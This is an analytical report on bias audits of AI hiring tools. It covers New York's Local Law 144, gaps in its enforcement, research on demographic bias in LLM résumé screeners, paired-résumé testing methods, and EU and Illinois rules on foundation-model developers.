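A student who found no audit could not conclude that the employer was breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is an AEDT and don't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

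They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, or may not have heard of the law. It may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have received an audit and kept it private to avoid legal risk, sent its notices directly to applicants, or posted the documents where few people would look. Only some of these are violations, and a job seeker who finds no documents can't tell which explanation applies.

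A business can easily move a tool outside the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant part in the decision. An agency that ranks people by a weighted total can meet that condition by giving the recruiter's rating the same weight as the tool's score. Nobody checks whether recruiters then follow the formula or keep relying on the score.

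*Auditing Work* traces this discretion to the way the city wrote its rule. In the study, Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments on the final draft. Thirteen came from civil society organizations, seven from developers of these systems, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from job platforms, with little from unions. Groves and colleagues concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of an AEDT so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

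Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and conducted 16 interviews, which cover only the law's first six months. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part. Interviewees had trouble getting data, largely because the law places the audit duty on employers and employment agencies alone. The city left vendors out mainly because they were unlikely to be based in New York, so auditors depended on companies that had no duty under the law to help them. Interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the study found people filling four different roles under that title and selling different services.

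Groves and colleagues say the law doesn't cover job platforms either, because platforms don't make the final hiring decision. That reason is doubtful, because the law covers screening at any stage. The more likely reason is that a platform is not the employer and, in many cases, not an employment agency.

Employers with bad audit results have a reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the fines for non-compliance, and a published ratio of 0.60 would help a plaintiff start one. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, or $1,500 a day. That figure leaves out the separate violation for each applicant who receives no notice, so a large employer could in theory owe more. No federal agency has offered protection to employers that publish.

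This probably affects which results the public sees. The reports the students collected included 13 distinct ones with 386 impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of those ratios were above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high share. If companies with low ratios tend not to publish their audits, the published figures make hiring tools look fairer than they are, by an amount no one can measure.

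### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations and covering tools from 22 vendors. Many reports gave results for several tools or positions, so the researchers counted 116 audits in all. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, wrote more than half of the reports.

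The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but some of that software only stores and sorts applications, which the law doesn't cover.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real hiring and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data was worthless as evidence. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another the data gave every group the same selection rate. With enough invented applicants, random scores put about half of each group above the median, so every impact ratio comes out close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

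At least one impact ratio below 0.8 appeared in 53% of the audits, but in only 23% of the separate sets of results by sex, by race, and by the two combined. The share of audits is higher because an audit counts if any of its sets has a low ratio. None of the sets by sex alone had a ratio below 0.8, so if every audit contained all three sets, about a third of the sets involving race had one.

Those sets divide applicants into more, smaller categories, so chance produces more low ratios in them. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which groups had higher rates, as one would expect if small numbers of applicants caused many of the low ratios.

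The same audits can therefore produce both a reassuring headline and an alarming one, and both can be true. The reports the students found had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of reports would contain at least one that did. A vendor could accurately advertise that 96% of its ratios were at least 0.8, and a critic could accurately reply that most of its customers' reports included one below 0.8.

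Missing data limits what any of these ratios can show. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds showing that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28% could be below 0.8 under the milder assumption that they were distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

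Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools have a true ratio below 0.8. But even under the milder assumption, more than a quarter of the published ratios are too uncertain to show that a group's rate was above four-fifths of the top rate.

The researchers also couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. In 62% they couldn't identify the job or type of position, and in a few they couldn't identify the auditor. Some tables gave a selection rate that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

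Employers are supposed to renew the audit every year. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 may not have been due for renewal when the search ended, and some employers may have stopped using the tool. Several companies or auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report vanished from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from the study.

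### The same figures on different careers pages

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers had posted audits with many identical results, and called these "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results for the vendor HireVue's tools. All the duplicates came from audits by DCI Consulting, and all but one concerned HireVue. The researchers couldn't establish the cause in every case, but listed pooled data, a shared underlying audit and coincidence as possible explanations.

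Sharing is legal, and it is the cheapest way for a vendor's customers to comply. But an airline, a bank, a drug company and a clothing retailer hire for very different jobs. A JetBlue applicant could not tell from a shared audit how many of the people in it, if any, had applied to JetBlue. An applicant to the staffing agency would have the same problem. It would be worse if she wanted to know about Client A, because the agency's own figures already combine many clients.

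Duplicates also make the public record look larger than it is. If four employers post the same analysis, a researcher who counts postings finds four audits, but only one auditor looked at one set of data. Duplication was less extreme in the students' search, where 18 employers had posted reports and 13 of the reports were distinct. Any mistake in a shared audit, or any generous choice about which data to include, appears on every customer's website.

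Companies sometimes claim more than the audits support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version omitted the number of applicants in each group and whether any were missing demographic data. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every line of its dashboard green for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of the people they had scored. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

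### The state checks the city's work

The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits state and local agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting, both give the main results. DCI Consulting sells these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.

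The state's auditors interviewed city staff, read DCWP's procedures, and made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line. They also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential instances of non-compliance, where DCWP had found one. These involved the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, or the public posting. According to DLA Piper, DCWP's staff had neither used their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

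All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so each had at least tried to comply. The comparison measures how well the city reviews published audits and does not cover companies that posted none. The 17 are also only potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to investigate all of them fully, though it may review some.

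Only two complaints about hiring tools reached the department in the two years, according to Hoodline (2026). One explanation is that applicants who received no notice don't know they have anything to complain about. The complaint system may also be part of the reason, because 75% of the state auditors' test calls to 311 never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. But the complaint system explains less, because if real callers had fared as badly as the test callers, two complaints would represent only about eight attempts in two years.

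The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, use the technology office's expertise, monitor whether companies renew their audits, conduct interviews, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources.

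The department's first argument is weak because it waits for complaints and received two, so it would lack such evidence even if violations were common. Its second argument is a matter of priorities. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

### The new commissioner

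Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff and that the department now has a Research and Analytics Division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, and Local Law 144 is one of them.

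The cases the department has publicized concern other laws. Levine (2026), in *Remarks at the California Law Review Spring 2026 Symposium*, mentioned nearly $5 million recovered from three delivery companies that underpaid workers, and nearly $2 million for workers whose scheduling rights were violated at Taco Bell, Dunkin' Donuts and the clothing company Theory. The rules in those cases set clear limits, such as a minimum rate of pay.

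In the same speech he rejected the idea that the answer to unequal power is "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools". He was talking about prices and wages set by algorithms and did not mention hiring software. But Local Law 144 requires disclosure and sets no minimum standard for the audit result, so his department now enforces the sort of rule he thinks protects people least.

No report of a fine under the law had appeared by early December 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, but Timko and Schmidt, summarizing the Comptroller's findings, call such actions "rare", which implies there were some. The city may also have settled cases without announcing them.

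Some websites report, without giving a source, that the city changed the rule in June 2026. The city's pages don't support this. In late July, DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still gave an effective date of July 5, 2023. "Updated" refers to that 2023 rule. In late August, the department's page on the law still listed the 2023 rule and the FAQ, with no amendment. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists rule changes planned until June 2027. The changes planned for Chapter 5 of the department's rules, which contains the hiring-tool rule, concern hidden fees, tax preparers, subscriptions and funeral prices.

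New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. In May, Hoodline reported on a proposal for a city watchdog on AI. Neither changes what an employer or agency must audit or publish.

### The case for the law

Defenders of Local Law 144 can point first to how much more is public now. The pymetrics audit of 2020 was possibly the first of its kind, but in the 16 months after the law took effect, outsiders found 116 audits. Gerchick and colleagues have turned them into an open dataset, and lists of published audits let the Comptroller test the city's work. Publishing the figures also lets readers find mistakes, as in pymetrics' 2023 summary. That 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8 also suggests that companies didn't publish only flattering results.

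The law may also have changed some employers' behavior, although no fines are known. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some New York employers avoided such tools because of it. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the software. If a recruiter now reads the résumés, the law requires no audit of the recruiter, who may be more biased than the tool was. It is also unclear whether applicants gained where employers kept the software but gave people more say in decisions to fall outside the law's definition.

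Employers complained mainly about delay. In a 2022 comment to DCWP, NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and couldn't process them without data analytics. It feared that the ten-day notice period would slow nurse hiring. The final rule causes less delay than NYU Langone feared, because an employer that posts a general notice ten business days before first using the tool doesn't have to wait again for each vacancy.

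Liz O'Sullivan of the audit firm Parity raised the opposite concern in the same round of comments. She wrote that her firm's earlier audits had gone far deeper than the city's draft required, and she worried that clients would lose interest in thorough audits once the law defined a narrow one as sufficient. She also pointed out that a useless tool can look fair, because a tool that rejects everyone or chooses at random treats all groups alike.

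*Auditing Work* calls the law's basic theory faulty. The city expected applicants to read the audits and make informed choices, and employers and vendors to respond with fairer tools. For that plan to work, the woman in the example would have to find the agency's summary, realize that the ratio came mostly from other businesses' applicants, and be in a position to apply elsewhere. The published audits have been more useful to researchers, journalists and the Comptroller, who can compare many of them and have no job at stake.

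### How to read an intermediary's audit

Suppose a client, an applicant or an inspector has nothing but the summary on the staffing agency's website. These checks need no access to anyone's records:

1. Find the name of the tool, its version and the date of the audit. An audit more than a year old no longer satisfies the law, and one from before the vendor changed its model describes a different product.
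2. Find out who the auditor is, who hired it and what else it sells to the vendor or the agency. If the summary doesn't mention this, the auditor's own website may list its services.
3. See whether the data came from real applicants. If the auditor used test data, the summary should explain how it made the data and why real data was insufficient. Ratios that are all almost exactly 1 suggest random or artificially balanced data.
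4. Look for the number of employers in the data, the kinds of job, and the agency's share of the applicants. If these are missing, treat the audit as evidence about the vendor's customers in general. Searching the web for a distinctive figure, such as the total number of applicants, may turn up the same audit on other companies' sites.
5. Check what counts as success. A rate of scoring above the median doesn't show who clears the agency's cut-off of 70, and neither figure shows who was among the ten names sent to Client A.
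6. Check the arithmetic of the selection rates, and check that the combined categories of race and sex add up to the totals.
7. Compare the number of applicants of unknown race or sex with the size of each group. Dividing a group's ratio by one plus the unknowns as a fraction of that group's known applicants gives the lowest ratio possible if they all belonged to it and none advanced. With a published ratio of 0.93, 7,000 women and 1,500 people of unknown sex, the result is 0.93 / 1.21, or 0.77. Using all known applicants in place of the women gives the lowest ratio under the milder assumption.
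8. Look for missing groups, which may have fallen below the 2% limit, and for ratios above 1, which the city's formula doesn't produce.
9. Read the rates along with the ratios. Fred Oswald of Rice University noted in a comment to DCWP that rates of 1.5% and 2% break the four-fifths rule, although they differ by half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% don't, although they differ by 19 points.
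10. List what the audit leaves out. A New York audit doesn't have to cover age, disability, the agency's searches of its own résumé files, or the client's choice among the people it receives.
11. Ignore words such as "passed" and "bias-free". The city sets no passing mark, so any verdict reflects a standard that the auditor or the vendor chose.

Client A can send the unanswered questions to the agency and make the answers a condition of the next contract. An applicant has less leverage, but if the summary is missing or more than a year old, she can report it through DCWP's online form instead of calling 311. The state's auditors found no explicit instructions on the form for complaints about hiring tools, so she should cite Local Law 144 by name.

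## Auditing a foundation model inside a vendor's product

The summaries that employers post under New York's law name a vendor's tool but need not mention the developer's foundation model, which in the example chain reads the résumé and produces the score. An auditor therefore has to find out whether a result for the model or the vendor's product still holds once the agency has set up the product for Client B.

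### What the model receives

Several businesses shape the text that the model receives and the score it returns:

- The developer trained the model on a vast body of text, then trained it further to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. It may also place its own rules ahead of anything a customer writes.
- The vendor writes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that takes priority over later text. It gives the model a role, such as recruiter, and a scoring scale.
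- The vendor may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the vendor's choosing, such as past hiring decisions. This changes the model itself, so an auditor who reads the prompt will see no trace of it.
- Some products retrieve documents, such as a client's careers page or profiles of successful employees, and add passages from them to the prompt.
- The agency's recruiter adds the job criteria. The cut-off and the limit on names apply only after the score comes back.
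- Client A or Client B supplies the job description.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that each business can add instructions without seeing what the others wrote, so possibly nobody knows the full text. They also tested whether the position of a sentence matters. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models then described various groups of people and ranked cases in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. In five of the six models, the tone of the descriptions varied more with the user's group when the group was given in the system prompt, and the rankings also differed between the two positions.

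The study suggests that a sentence about Client B could have one effect in the vendor's system prompt and another in the box where the recruiter types criteria, although the study was not about hiring and its groups were the model's audience, not candidates. An auditor who puts the sentence in a different place from where it appears in the product is therefore testing a different configuration.

### Company details and strict instructions

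*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a good result can disappear between layers. Earlier studies had found that a short instruction to disregard race and sex removed most bias from a model's hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this in a simple setting, but when they added the sort of detail a real customer would supply, the bias returned.

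The researchers used 111 résumés of information-technology workers and changed the names to signal race and sex. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models that anyone can download. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in one open model, Mistral Small. With details about Meta, the three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

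Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10% brought it back. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points, and wherever a gap appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

These gaps could not have been predicted from the prompts. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap there, but deleting them left it about the same size. The models' explanations didn't reveal the gaps either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its stated reasoning mentioned race or sex. An auditor may therefore find no signs of bias in a screener's written justifications even when its scores are biased.

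The "top 10%" instruction matters for the example chain because the agency can be strict in two ways that look like the same business rule on paper. It can score everyone with an ordinary prompt and then send only the ten highest-scoring names, in which case the prompt doesn't include how selective the client is. Or the recruiter can type the restriction into the criteria, where it may change how the model evaluates each person.

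Most of the study's prompts contained no detailed job description, which any real screener would have, and it compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. The commercial models it tested all have successors now. The study is good evidence that bias can return when a customer adds text, but it does not predict the size or direction of the gap in a product built today.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a remedy that works inside the model. They located the internal signals that separate Black from White candidates and men from women, and fixed those signals at the midpoint between the groups while the model ran. This held the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Because the method requires control of the model's internals, a vendor that runs an open model on its own computers could use it, but one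 that rents a developer's hosted model could not.

### The model, the role and the job ad

Changing only the model can reverse an audit's result. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, giving each the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, said yes to candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Seven of those nine results remained significant after correction for the number of models tested.

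The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap in either comparison. The contrast between generations rests on a single model from 2023, so it is safer to conclude that models differ than that the industry has changed steadily. The prompts gave only each job's employer, title, location and date. A vendor that cited GPT-5.4-mini's result for its own product would be relying on a test that included neither the vendor's prompt nor any client's text.

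An older experiment shows how much the task matters. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had eight models rate applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from their résumés and interview transcripts. The models, which included a version of GPT-3.5, generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. Gao and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-3.5-turbo with a yes-or-no question about entry-level jobs. These models are now outdated, but an auditor who relied on either study would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other's task. Gaebler and colleagues' own results were fairly stable. Rewording the prompt, adding an anti-discrimination instruction and moving the job to a mostly White school district in West Virginia did not change the pattern in GPT-3.5. Some results therefore do carry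 over to other settings, but auditors can only find out which ones by testing.

The role a vendor gives the model can also affect bias. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history but different signals of sex and of racial or ethnic group. Five models, in the role of either a "regular recruiter" or a "senior HR expert", estimated salaries from them. The estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for men in every combination of model and role. Changing the role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others. Part of the gap came from adjectives added to the résumés, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with the same adjectives for both sexes, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role but in only one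 in the HR expert role.

At the client's layer, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who both work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied only the wording of the job ad in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. With ads in a cooperative style, women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. With ads in a competitive style, women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85, so women went from 0.42 ahead to 0.13 behind. The ads also had different job titles, but the drop for women was nearly as large when the models saw only the descriptions.

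They found a larger effect for race. Black candidates scored 8.45 with ads that stressed equal opportunity and 6.25 with ads that stressed "cultural fit" and polish. White candidates scored 7.16 and 6.16, respectively. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the prompts stated the candidate's race and sex, which a résumé seldom does. The scores also measured how well a job suited a person, as a job recommender would, and were not used to decide who advanced. Still, Client B's human-resources department could rewrite a job ad without knowing that it was also changing how a screening tool scored candidates.

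### Paired résumés, one layer at a time

Because results may not carry over, an auditor should run the same test at each layer. The usual test, which social scientists developed for studying human employers, submits pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. In the example chain it would work like this:

1. Take 1,000 résumés suited to the scheduling job at Client B and remove the names and other personal details.
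2. Make two copies of each. Give one a name common in group X and the other a name common in group Y. Use hundreds of names, because any single name can also suggest a person's class or nationality. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group.
3. Ask the model to guess the group of a sample of candidates, to check that the names convey what the auditor intended.
4. Submit all 2,000 résumés to the developer's model with a plain question, such as whether to recommend the candidate.
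5. Submit them to the vendor's product with its standard settings and an ordinary job ad.
6. Submit them through the agency's own account with the settings for Client B. In this example, the client has asked for a strict search, so the recruiter has added a description of the hospital chain and an instruction to recommend only the top tenth of candidates.

For each layer the auditor counts the recommendations, and also the pairs in which only one of the two copies got one. These results are invented:

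| Layer | Group X names recommended | Group Y names recommended | Ratio, Y to X | Pairs where only X succeeded | Pairs where only Y succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model, plain question | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 12 | 12 |
| Vendor's product, standard settings | 480 | 470 | 0.98 | 25 | 15 |
| Client B's selective prompt | 100 | 76 | 0.76 | 30 | 6 |

The developer could truthfully report no gap and the vendor a negligible one, even though candidates with group Y names would be about a quarter less likely to reach Client B.

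To see whether chance could explain a gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, as Gao and colleagues did. It ignores pairs in which both copies got the same answer, because they say nothing about the name:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs in the last two columns. Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The result for the vendor's product is 9² / 40 = 2.0, which is below 3.84. The result for Client B is 23² / 36 = 14.7, and chance would produce a value that large less than one time in 1,000. If an auditor treated the 2,000 résumés as unrelated people, chance would produce a gap as large as Client B's about 6% of the time. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both copies have the same qualifications.

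The auditor should report the gap in percentage points as well as the ratio. The gap grew from 1 point under the vendor's standard settings to 2.4 points under Client B's prompt, a real but modest increase. The ratio fell much further because Client B accepts so few people. With 480 recommendations for group X, a gap of 2.4 points would give a ratio of 0.95. The auditor also needs more pairs when a client is selective. With 100 pairs, the same rates would have produced about three pairs favoring X and perhaps one favoring Y, too few to conclude anything.

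The auditor next has to find which addition caused the gap. Client B's settings added a company description and a strict instruction, so the auditor runs the test with neither, with each alone and with both. The combined test is needed because Karvonen and Marks found that combinations could produce or remove bias in ways that the separate parts did not suggest. If the instruction caused the gap, the agency can delete it and apply the limit after scoring. It should then test again, since a stricter cut-off can also lower the ratio.

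Because scores can vary from run to run, the auditor should submit each copy several times and include control pairs with two names from the same group. If the product compares candidates side by side, the auditor should also submit each pair in both orders to cancel the effect of order. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit (the researchers fixed their plan in advance) that found that ties and the order of the candidates affected results about as much as demographic signals did.

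Cen and Alur recommend framing an audit as a hypothesis test, which requires the auditor to decide beforehand what evidence would count and how many false alarms to tolerate. This helps here because a layered test produces many results, and the risk of a false alarm grows with each one, as it does when an auditor tests many clients.

Anyone who can buy access to the developer's model can run the first test, unless the vendor has fine-tuned the model. The second needs the vendor's cooperation or a trial account. The agency can run the third through its own account if the vendor's terms allow it, and doesn't need to see the system prompt or know which model the product uses. The third test includes the effects of every layer below it, so it is the one to run if the budget covers only one.

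### What name swaps leave out

A paired test gives both groups identical qualifications to measure how the software treats a name. Because real applicants' résumés differ, the test does not measure what happens to the agency's applicants.

Suppose the vendor's prompt penalizes gaps in employment. The screener recommends 50% of people without a gap and 10% of people with one, and it ignores names, so the paired test gives a ratio of 1.00. But if 40% of the women who apply have a gap, compared with 10% of the men, the screener recommends 34% of the women and 46% of the men, a ratio of 0.74. The job may or may not justify penalizing gaps, but the paired test could not show that this needed to be checked.

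Deleting names has the same weakness. Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, and the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed. The models could still infer race and sex accurately from what was left. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 résumés for Singapore's labor market. The variants signaled race and sex through languages, hobbies, volunteering and student activities, which remain in an anonymized résumé. The models favored the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers also found that asking for an explanation may amplify the bias, whereas asking models to reason first removed bias in one setting that Karvonen and Marks tested.

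Adding more of these markers may not make the test more realistic. *PopResume* (2026) objects that inserting group signals into a résumé breaks their real connections with the rest of a person's history. A résumé that combines one group's clubs with another group's typical career may resemble no actual applicant. Adding more markers also makes it harder to tell which one caused a gap.

The agency still needs the selection rates of its real applicants, which reflect employment gaps, hobbies and everything else in an application. In Gaebler and colleagues' data, which groups had higher rates depended on the cut-off. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White ones, but White applicants had the higher rate when the next rating down also counted as success. The 801 applicants were too few to estimate either difference precisely. The paired test doesn't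 require real applicants, so the agency could run it before using the screener for Client B, then check selection rates after a few months of real use.

### Changes after the audit

An audit describes the product on the day of the test. Any layer can change afterward, and some changes give no outward sign.

Developers often let customers request a hosted model either as a fixed version, usually identified by a date, or by a general name that points to whichever version is current. Researchers normally choose fixed versions so that others can repeat their work. If the vendor's software uses the general name, the developer can replace the model overnight without the vendor changing a setting, and the screener's name, prompt and login page would stay the same.

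Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a vendor that kept their prompt but switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have gone from favoring White names by 2.12 points to favoring Black names by 0.61. They compared separate releases, so their results don't show how much smaller, unannounced updates matter.

Using a fixed version prevents unexpected model updates, but the product still needs testing. Developers eventually retire old versions, and the vendor must then switch, perhaps at short notice. The vendor can also still edit its prompt, which takes minutes and may seem trivial to the engineer who does it. The two roles in Keita and colleagues' comparison differed only in the wording "regular recruiter" and "senior HR expert".

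Laws differ on whether a change calls for a new assessment. New York's bias audit follows the calendar. Cen and Alur list several laws that also respond to events. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, and Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal institutions requires a review when a system changes. An agency can set its own triggers, which should reflect the layer that changed:

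| Event | Who learns of it first | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces or retires a model version | Developer, then vendor | Every layer, before the switch if possible |
| The vendor edits its prompt, fine-tunes the model or changes the documents it retrieves | Vendor | The product, then each client's current settings |
| A recruiter changes the job criteria | Agency | Settings for that job |
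| A recruiter changes the cut-off or the limit on names | Agency | Nothing new; recalculate ratios from stored scores |
| A client rewrites its job ad or company description | Client | Settings for that client |
| Selection rates shift without any known change | Agency | The whole product, starting with a request for the vendor's change log |
| A year passes | Everyone | Full audit with real applicants' data |

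The fifth and sixth rows need the most attention. A client has no reason to think of its job ad as part of a screening tool, so the agency has to watch for edits to it. An unexplained shift in selection rates may be the only evidence of an unannounced update, but it may also mean that different people have started to apply. The agency can find out which by rescoring a set of old résumés. If the new scores differ from the originals by more than the usual random variation, the software has changed.

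Retesting this often is practical because the paired test needs relatively few requests. A thousand pairs make 2,000 requests, or 10,000 if the auditor submits each request five times. Keita and colleagues planned almost 1.5 million requests for a single study. An agency or vendor could run a standard set automatically after every change, much as software companies test new code. A vendor might adjust its prompt until its product does well on the standard set, so an outside auditor should keep some of the résumés secret and replace them regularly.

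### What a developer must give the vendor

The vendor can test the developer's model, but only the developer can supply some facts about it. The EU AI Act requires developers to hand over some of this information. The Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and its developer the model's provider. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties, which have applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*.

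The developer has to keep information and documentation up to date for businesses that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. This must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and let them meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the items listed in European Commission's *Annex XII*:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable-use policy
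- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer selected it

The list does not require bias test results or advance notice of a new version. The developer must record its evaluation results in a separate file and give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Regulators can therefore get the developer's test results, but a vendor that builds its product on the model has no explicit right to see them.

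A vendor could still argue that the developer owes it more information. The Act makes the vendor responsible for checking its hiring system for bias, and the information it receives must be enough for it to meet its obligations. If a developer knows that its model rates some groups lower in hiring tasks, withholding that would be hard to reconcile with a duty to explain the model's limitations. The developer would reply that the annex sets out the minimum in detail and leaves bias out, and that the Act protects its trade secrets. The vendor would do better to ask for the developer's bias test results in its contract.

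The model's developer owes this duty to the business that builds the system, so the staffing agency and its clients can't rely on it unless they have become providers themselves. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A vendor that builds on an open model may therefore receive less paperwork. But it can keep its own copy, which no one can update without its knowledge, and it can adjust the model's internals as Karvonen and Marks did.

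### Illinois's audits of developers

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law doesn't cover hiring, so a developer's clean audit is not evidence about how a screener performs in hiring.

Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" from January 1, 2028, and to comply with it. An earlier version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer is large if its annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million. Under that version, the framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths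 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The yearly audit checks whether the developer has met these requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same scope in the signed law. The auditor reports on how the company manages extreme risks and does not test whether its model scores men and women alike. A developer could pass every year even if its model disadvantaged applicants in every product built on it. The state's Human Rights Act covers discrimination by hiring software.

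The bill's terms are still a useful model for hiring auditors. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. New York's law lacks the competence and access requirements.

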